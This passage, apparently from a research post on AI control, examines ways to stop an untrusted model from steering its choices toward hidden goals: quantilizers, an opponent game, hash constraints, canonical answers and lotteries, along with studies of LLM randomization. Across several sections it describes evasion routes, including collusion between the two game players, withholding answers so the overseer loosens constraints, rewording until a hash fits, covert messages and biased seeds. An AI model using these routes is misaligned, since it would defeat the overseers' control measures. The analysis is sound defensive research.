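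A simple approximation is to draw n answers from the trusted model and use the one with the highest reward. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n drawn, so its probability grows by at most a factor of n. The operator can enforce this limit by counting the draws, without relying on training to find an optimum.

The guarantee weakens when harm takes several steps. Suppose an attack needs an opening in each of three programs, and the trusted distribution produces each opening independently 1% of the time. All three occur together once in a million cases. With q = 10%, each opening could occur up to 10% of the time, so the attack could succeed once in a thousand cases. The risk of the whole attack can therefore rise a thousandfold even though the expected harm from each program rises at most tenfold.

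Quantilizers also have the limit on ability that concerned Pfau. If people find a correct answer to a hard problem only once in a million attempts, q must be about one in a million to get reliable answers. The bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm, so a flaw that people would introduce once in a million programs could appear in every program the quantilizer writes.

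## Randomization enforced by an opponent or by outside coins

Entropy bonuses reward a policy as much for a new variable name as for a new design, and quantilizers need a distribution of answers that people already trust. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving propose a game in which an opponent looks for whatever the policy fails to vary. They credit David "Davidad" Dalrymple with the idea of controlling entropy through a game. In other methods, the overseer or a random number generator makes the choice instead of the policy.

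### A game against a secret classifier

The players are Alice, the policy that does the work, and Bob, her opponent. Bob uses classifiers, which are rules that label each possible answer "evil" or "not evil". The labels don't need to have anything to do with real harm. A round goes as follows:

1. Bob reads the task and chooses a classifier, which he keeps secret from Alice.
2. Alice gives her answer.
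3. If the classifier doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins only if he can write an answer with a similar visible reward that his classifier doesn't label evil.

The last rule stops Bob from labelling everything evil, since he has to leave himself at least one good answer. "Similar" presumably has to mean "at least about as good". Otherwise Alice could win by giving an answer so bad that no good replacement would count as similar.

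Take a task with four correct answers. Bob does best by labelling three of them evil and accepting the fourth, because each further answer he accepts gives Alice another way to win. Alice then wins only if she happens to give the one answer he accepts. If her choice is uneven, Bob accepts one of her rare answers:

| How often Alice gives each answer | Alice's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% |
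| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |

Alice's chance of winning equals the probability of her rarest answer, which is highest when all four are equally likely. Bob also has to choose evenly, or Alice would favour the answer he accepts most often. With unlimited computing power, these two even choices are the game's only equilibrium. (The notation in the post could also mean that Bob labels just one answer evil. But he would then win only a quarter of the time, and the proof sketch in a footnote counts the answers that Bob accepts.)

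An even choice doesn't make every answer safe. Pfau and Irving start with the weak goal that at least half of Alice's answers are good. To reach it, they make the "symmetric solutions assumption" that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar visible reward. This would hold if bad outputs were good outputs with a few subtle flaws, and removing those flaws didn't change the reward much.

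The bound of one half also requires that different bad outputs have different good neighbours. Suppose a clean program has nine variants, each with a different flaw. Every variant is near the clean program, but choosing uniformly among all ten programs gives a flawed one 90% of the time. Pfau and Irving say that a finer analysis would first have to define "near".

### Why Bob needs a small set of classifiers

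At its exact equilibrium, the unrestricted game leads the policy to choose evenly among equally good answers, as an entropy bonus does, but its incentives can be extremely weak away from that equilibrium. With n equally good answers, Alice can win at most one round in n, so a policy that ignores the game and always gives the same answer loses at most 1/n. If a task has a million correct programs, that loss is at most one in a million, which is smaller than the shortfall almost any training process will leave.

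The remedy is to limit Bob to classifiers that pick out meaningful differences. The earlier function with two designs, one of them vulnerable, and ten variables has 2¹¹, or 2,048, correct versions. In the unrestricted game, a coder that varies the names but always uses the vulnerable design lowers its chance of winning by only 1/2,048. If Bob can only label one design or the other evil, a coder that uses both equally often wins half its rounds, while the biased coder wins none. The bias now lowers the chance of winning by 0.5, or 1,024 times as much.

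Small biases are also penalized more heavily here than under a KL penalty. A 60:40 tilt towards the vulnerable design lowers Alice's chance of winning by 0.10, and a 51:49 tilt lowers it by 0.01. Reducing the tilt tenfold reduces the loss tenfold, whereas a KL penalty would fall about a hundredfold. But Bob must notice the tilt before he can exploit it, and telling 51:49 from an even choice takes about 10,000 rounds.

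Pfau and Irving suggest limiting Bob to short prompts. A base model calculates the probability of Alice's answer with and without Bob's prompt, and the answer counts as evil if the prompt makes it less likely. For example, the prompt "use only widely used libraries" would make a program with an obscure library less likely, so that program would count as evil. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Bob can't waste rounds on renamings. The method also avoids training the two models on long dialogues.

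Pfau and Irving expect training to converge exponentially faster than with an entropy bonus on tokens if prompts can describe every property that matters for safety and their length grows only with the logarithm of the answer's length. For a program of 1,000 tokens, the prompts might be around ten tokens long. The approach depends on the assumption that a short prompt can distinguish every kind of evil output from the rest. A message hidden with a secret key would probably violate this assumption, since a base model couldn't recognize it from a short description. Pfau and Irving left covert messages aside when they designed the game.

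Bob also introduces a risk of collusion. If he and Alice share a misaligned goal, he might never try the classifiers that would expose her. When Alice always uses the vulnerable design, Bob could win every round by accepting only the safe one. If he instead accepts one of the two designs at random, he wins half his rounds, which a developer might mistake for the equilibrium. To check for this, a developer could hold Alice fixed and train a new Bob, as in the earlier test for exploration hacking, here starting from a different base model. If the new Bob wins much more often, the old one was either holding back or worse at the game.

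### Bob can flip the labels

Greenblatt objected in the comments that Bob can turn any useful classifier around. If a prompt can label vulnerable programs evil, another prompt can label safe programs evil. With only these two classifiers, the game becomes:

| | Bob labels vulnerable programs evil | Bob labels safe programs evil |
|---|---|---|
| Alice writes a safe program | Alice wins | Bob wins |
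| Alice writes a vulnerable program | Bob wins | Alice wins |

If Alice always writes safe programs, she loses every round to a Bob who labels safe programs evil. At the equilibrium, she writes vulnerable programs half the time, even if she would otherwise never have written any. If only 10% of correct programs are vulnerable, the game makes her five times as likely to write a vulnerable program as a coder that picks correct programs at random. Greenblatt saw no way to turn this game into one that almost never encourages evil.

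Pfau first replied that he expects nearly all answers to be good when a policy samples in proportion to reward. If so, "always be nice" is close to the even choice that the game rewards, and "always be evil" is far from it. Greenblatt answered that this brings back the ideal optimum that the restricted classifiers were meant to replace, and Pfau agreed that the restricted game is significantly different.

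Pfau later argued that Bob prefers narrow classifiers to broad ones. Suppose there are ten approaches to a task, one of them vulnerable, and a prompt can single out each approach. Bob does best by accepting only one approach at a time, because Alice then wins only 10% of rounds. A classifier that labels just one approach evil would let her win 90%. At the equilibrium, Alice uses each approach 10% of the time, so the vulnerable approach's share falls from 50% to 10%. Pfau also expects it to be hard for one answer to serve many harmful goals without being visibly bad.

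More approaches give a better guarantee at the equilibrium but a weaker one near it. With m approaches, each should have a probability of 1/m. If Alice's chance of winning against a best-responding Bob is up to α below the best possible, each harmless approach may have a probability as low as 1/m − α, and the vulnerable one can take up the rest. Its share can then reach

1/m + (m − 1)α.

| Approaches that prompts can single out | Vulnerable share at the equilibrium | Highest share at α = 0.01 | Highest share at α = 0.0001 |
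|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |

The best number of approaches is about 1/√α, which limits the vulnerable share to roughly 2√α. Reducing that share to 2% would require training Alice to within 0.0001 of optimal. Pfau likewise guessed that most of the difficulty comes from how much room suboptimal play leaves. He thought a solution would probably need some way to judge which outputs are dangerous, which leads back to penalties based on human imitation.

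### Which guarantee the game could support

In the same discussion, Pfau distinguished three safety requirements. The weakest is that Alice avoids mode collapse, meaning her answers cover almost everything that would follow from a reasonable starting prompt. A stricter one is low correlation over side objectives, which makes it hard for Alice to choose flaws that serve the same goal across tasks. The strictest, for high-stakes settings, is a low total probability of serving any harmful goal.

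The game could probably prevent mode collapse, but that would give little protection. If nine of ten approaches are harmless, Alice could use each of those nine 1% of the time and still write vulnerable programs 91% of the time.

Low correlation is the most promising target. Suppose all of Alice's programs have an opening, but she has to spread the openings evenly over ten kinds, and an attack needs the same kind in three programs. If her choices are independent, three programs match only 1% of the time. Without the game, she could make them match every time. But the game doesn't help if the attack can use any three openings.

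Independence isn't automatic either, because each round of the game involves only one task. If Alice sees the date and Bob doesn't, she could use a different kind of opening each day. Over ten days, each kind would appear equally often, so Bob would have nothing to exploit, but all the programs from any one day would have the same kind of opening. To prevent this, Bob needs to see everything Alice sees.

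The high-stakes requirement seems unattainable because it would need far more classifiers that force good behaviour than classifiers that identify harm. Pfau called this a very strong assumption and doubted that it holds for prompts and backdoors in code.

When a reader asked how close the method was to working on a mildly superhuman system, Pfau proposed a test. Researchers would train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it further on the game. He would be fairly confident in the method if the vulnerability rate returned to its original level after a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of vulnerable examples. The test should also include an uncorrupted model, because the game would make it worse if Greenblatt's objection is right.

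Nobody appears to have published results from this test, or a theory of how the game behaves when the players have limited computing power. UK AISI lists "diversity games" among the methods researchers should try. It also asks about a related loop in which one side trains against its worst-case inspector while the other keeps repairing the inspector.

### Random constraints on the answer

An overseer could instead narrow the set of permitted answers until the policy has almost no choice. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of bits that looks arbitrary. The overseer picks a hash function at random and accepts only answers whose hash is all zeros. With a k-bit hash, about one answer in 2ᵏ qualifies. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani used random constraints of this kind in the 1980s to reduce a problem's many solutions to a single one.

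*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes this for a powerful, untrusted system it calls the Oracle. It assumes that acceptable answers are plentiful and dangerous ones are rare. Suppose there are a billion acceptable answers, a thousand of them dangerous, and the hash admits one answer in a million. About 1,000 acceptable answers remain. The chance that any dangerous answer remains is at most 0.1%, and so is the chance that no acceptable answer remains.

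If the hash allows only about one acceptable answer, the result is close to an even draw from all acceptable answers, or equivalently a quantilizer with a uniform trusted distribution. In the earlier example with 16 correct programs, a hash that allows each with probability 1/16 leaves at least one 64% of the time. In those cases, the coder can serve its side goal 15% of the time, compared with 81% without the hash.

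When the hash admits no correct program, the overseer has to draw a new hash. The coder can exploit this by claiming that nothing fits until a draw admits a program that suits its goal. Each draw has a 9.5% chance of admitting one, so the coder has a 39% chance of getting one within five draws. An honest coder would fail five times in a row only 0.6% of the time, so the overseer should become suspicious by then.

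Loosening the constraint is more dangerous than redrawing it. If the overseer in the larger example admitted one answer in a thousand instead of one in a million, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one dangerous answer qualified. *How to safely use an optimizer* warns that the Oracle might withhold answers to get the overseer to loosen the constraint. It suggests comparing several Oracles, but concedes that they could all follow the same strategy. UK AISI also asks for restrictions that a model can't weaken by deliberately underperforming.

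A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* disputed the assumption that dangerous answers are rare, because most computer systems are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them. A good plan for curing cancer might leave a database on its default password, letting strangers copy the Oracle's weights from it. The proposal's author accepted that the method only suits tasks where most acceptable answers are safe, but still thought it valuable to remove deliberate optimization for harm.

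The commenter also argued that one bit of choice could be enough, if the Oracle used it to pick the less secure of two databases. Another participant pointed out that two admissible answers don't always give the Oracle that choice, because the hash might admit two plans with the same database. If half of all acceptable plans use the insecure database, there is a 50% chance that a single random plan uses it and a 75% chance that at least one of two random plans does.

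### Rewording until the hash fits

For real programs, hashing fails for a more practical reason. In general, the only way to find a text with a given hash is to try many of them. A 20-bit constraint takes about a million attempts and a 40-bit one about a trillion. Pfau and Irving estimate that practical applications might need thousands of bits, because a program with hundreds of lines can vary so much in spacing, comments and names. No efficient algorithm can satisfy a constraint of that size.

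A smaller constraint doesn't restrict which solution the model can give because, as UK AISI points out, the model can reword its preferred solution until the hash fits. If the vulnerable design has 30 variables with two possible names each, a coder can write it in about a billion ways. A 20-bit hash admits around 1,000 of them, so the coder needs about a million attempts to find one.

The constraint affects the design only after nearly all the trivial variation is used up. UK AISI therefore asks how to isolate the parts of a solution that a constraint should apply to. For example, an overseer could hash only the list of imported libraries. But an overseer who knows which choices matter can often skip the hash and roll a die to decide which of six approved libraries the coder must use.

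### Canonical answers

The policy has no choice if a rule picks out one correct answer in advance, called the canonical answer. The rule could ask for the shortest correct program, with ties broken alphabetically.

Eran Gat and Shafi Goldwasser introduced a related idea in 2011 with pseudo-deterministic algorithms, which use random numbers but give the same answer, called the canonical answer, on almost every run. For example, an ordinary algorithm that looks for a large prime by testing random candidates finds a different prime each time, while a pseudo-deterministic one would almost always return the same prime, such as the smallest one above a given number. Later work on pseudo-deterministic proofs added a powerful prover that helps a weaker verifier find the canonical answer. A dishonest prover has only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept any other answer.

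A canonical rule, which requires the coder to submit the first correct program in a fixed order, would fit well into debate. The coder would claim that its program is correct and that no earlier program is. The reviewer could refute this by showing an earlier correct program, so a coder that skipped the canonical program to serve a side goal could lose reward. Because the rule allows only one program, the coder could not send a message through its choice. Separate answers to the same task that follow the rule would also match, so an overseer could use a majority vote to remove lies that appear at random.

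An honest coder usually can't find the first correct program, because it would have to rule out every earlier one. The reviewer could win by renaming a variable so that the program comes earlier in alphabetical order. If honest coders regularly lose this way, their losses will look the same as those of a coder with a hidden bias. The first correct program might also be unsafe. If 10% of correct programs are vulnerable, an ordering that ignores safety will pick a vulnerable one about 10% of the time.

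Partial rules are more practical. For example, a formatting tool can standardize spacing and variable names. In the example with two designs and ten variables, this removes 10 of the 11 bits that the coder could use for a message, but the coder can still pick the vulnerable design every time.

### Drawing lots from a list

An overseer could also ask the policy for several answers and draw one by lot. The policy then doesn't know which answer the overseer will use, but it still writes the list. With 16 correct programs, a coder would put as many programs that suit its side goal on the list as it could:

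| Programs on the list | How often the drawn program serves the side goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 16 | 10% |

The lottery removes the bias completely only when the list contains every correct program, and real tasks have far too many correct programs to list. If 100,000 out of a million correct programs suit the side goal, the coder can fill even a very long list with them. It could also list one vulnerable design sixteen times with different variable names. The coder can also send a message by including it in every program on the list.

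Asking several models for one program each would help if their biases differ, but asking three copies of the same model would not. If one of three models picks a program that serves the side goal and the other two choose at random, the drawn program serves that goal about 34% of the time.

### Whether language models can randomize

Both the lottery and Alice's equilibrium strategy require choosing each option with equal probability, which language models do badly when asked. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models a game with the same payoffs as the one with four answers. A model chose one of four servers to inspect, and an attacker who knew how often it inspected each one attacked the server it inspected least. Choosing evenly limits the attacker to a 75% success rate. Although the models were told to choose each server with equal probability,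 they chose so unevenly over 1,024 separate calls that the attacker would have succeeded 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

In the game against Bob, this corresponds to Alice winning between 0.1% and 3.4% of rounds instead of 25%. Nobody had given these models a side goal, so a large bias in such choices is weak evidence of a hidden purpose.

Models from more than one company show this result. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each model and distribution. Ten of the models failed the statistical test for every distribution, and the other passed for only one. The researchers also told six models to write multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over four positions. One of the six, GPT-OSS-120B, put 54.6% of the correct answers in position C and 4.5%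 in position A.

A model that randomizes well in one setting may not do so in another. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 chose fairly evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English, but that its choices collapsed completely when it was prompted in Chinese.

The sampler draws tokens at random, but a model's probabilities may heavily favour one answer. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, put 69% of its probability on the digit 3. The base version gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, which suggests that later training made the bias much worse. Changing the sampler's settings didn't solve the problem.

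These experiments tested models that were following instructions, so they don't show that training would fail in the game against Bob, where it would adjust Alice's probabilities directly and the sampler would make the draw for her. But the number task of GX-Chen and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would succeed. In that task, ordinary reinforcement learning nearly always left the model giving only one of two equally rewarded answers. Bob's play would discourage such a collapse, but nobody has shown that it would be enough to prevent one.

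Misaki and Akiba (2025) found in *String Seed of Thought* that models can randomize better when told to write a random string and then use it to choose. One method the models came up with was to add the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder. On an even choice among three options, the instruction reduced DeepSeek-R1's divergence from the target distribution by 95%.

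The method works because small biases in the characters cancel out. Misaki and Akiba prove that, if the characters are independent and none is too biased, the bias in the final choice shrinks exponentially with the length of the string. For example, with four options and 20 characters, that bias is below one in a million even if each character's remainder has a total variation distance of 0.25 from an even choice, meaning a quarter of the probability is misplaced.

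*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) combines two strings that the model writes itself. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that some frontier models can keep to low target rates without an outside source of randomness, though less reliably than with one.

But a model that writes its own random string can also choose one that leads to a particular answer. These methods help a cooperative model randomize but don't force an uncooperative one to. Gu and colleagues also found that models picked biased seeds when choosing their own. When the researchers supplied a random number instead, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters used it to choose among ten digits, and a standard test couldn't distinguish their choices from a uniform distribution.

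Access to a random number generator isn't always enough to make a model's choices random. When Gemini models could run code, they called a standard random function, but the program environment seemed to start from the same seed each time, so the results hardly varied. The results improved with instructions to set the seed from the clock, though Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow them.

An operator can avoid both problems by making the random draw outside the model. The model commits to four candidate answers in a fixed order, and the operator then draws a number from 1 to 4. Each number is equally likely whatever the model does, but the model still chooses the four answers.
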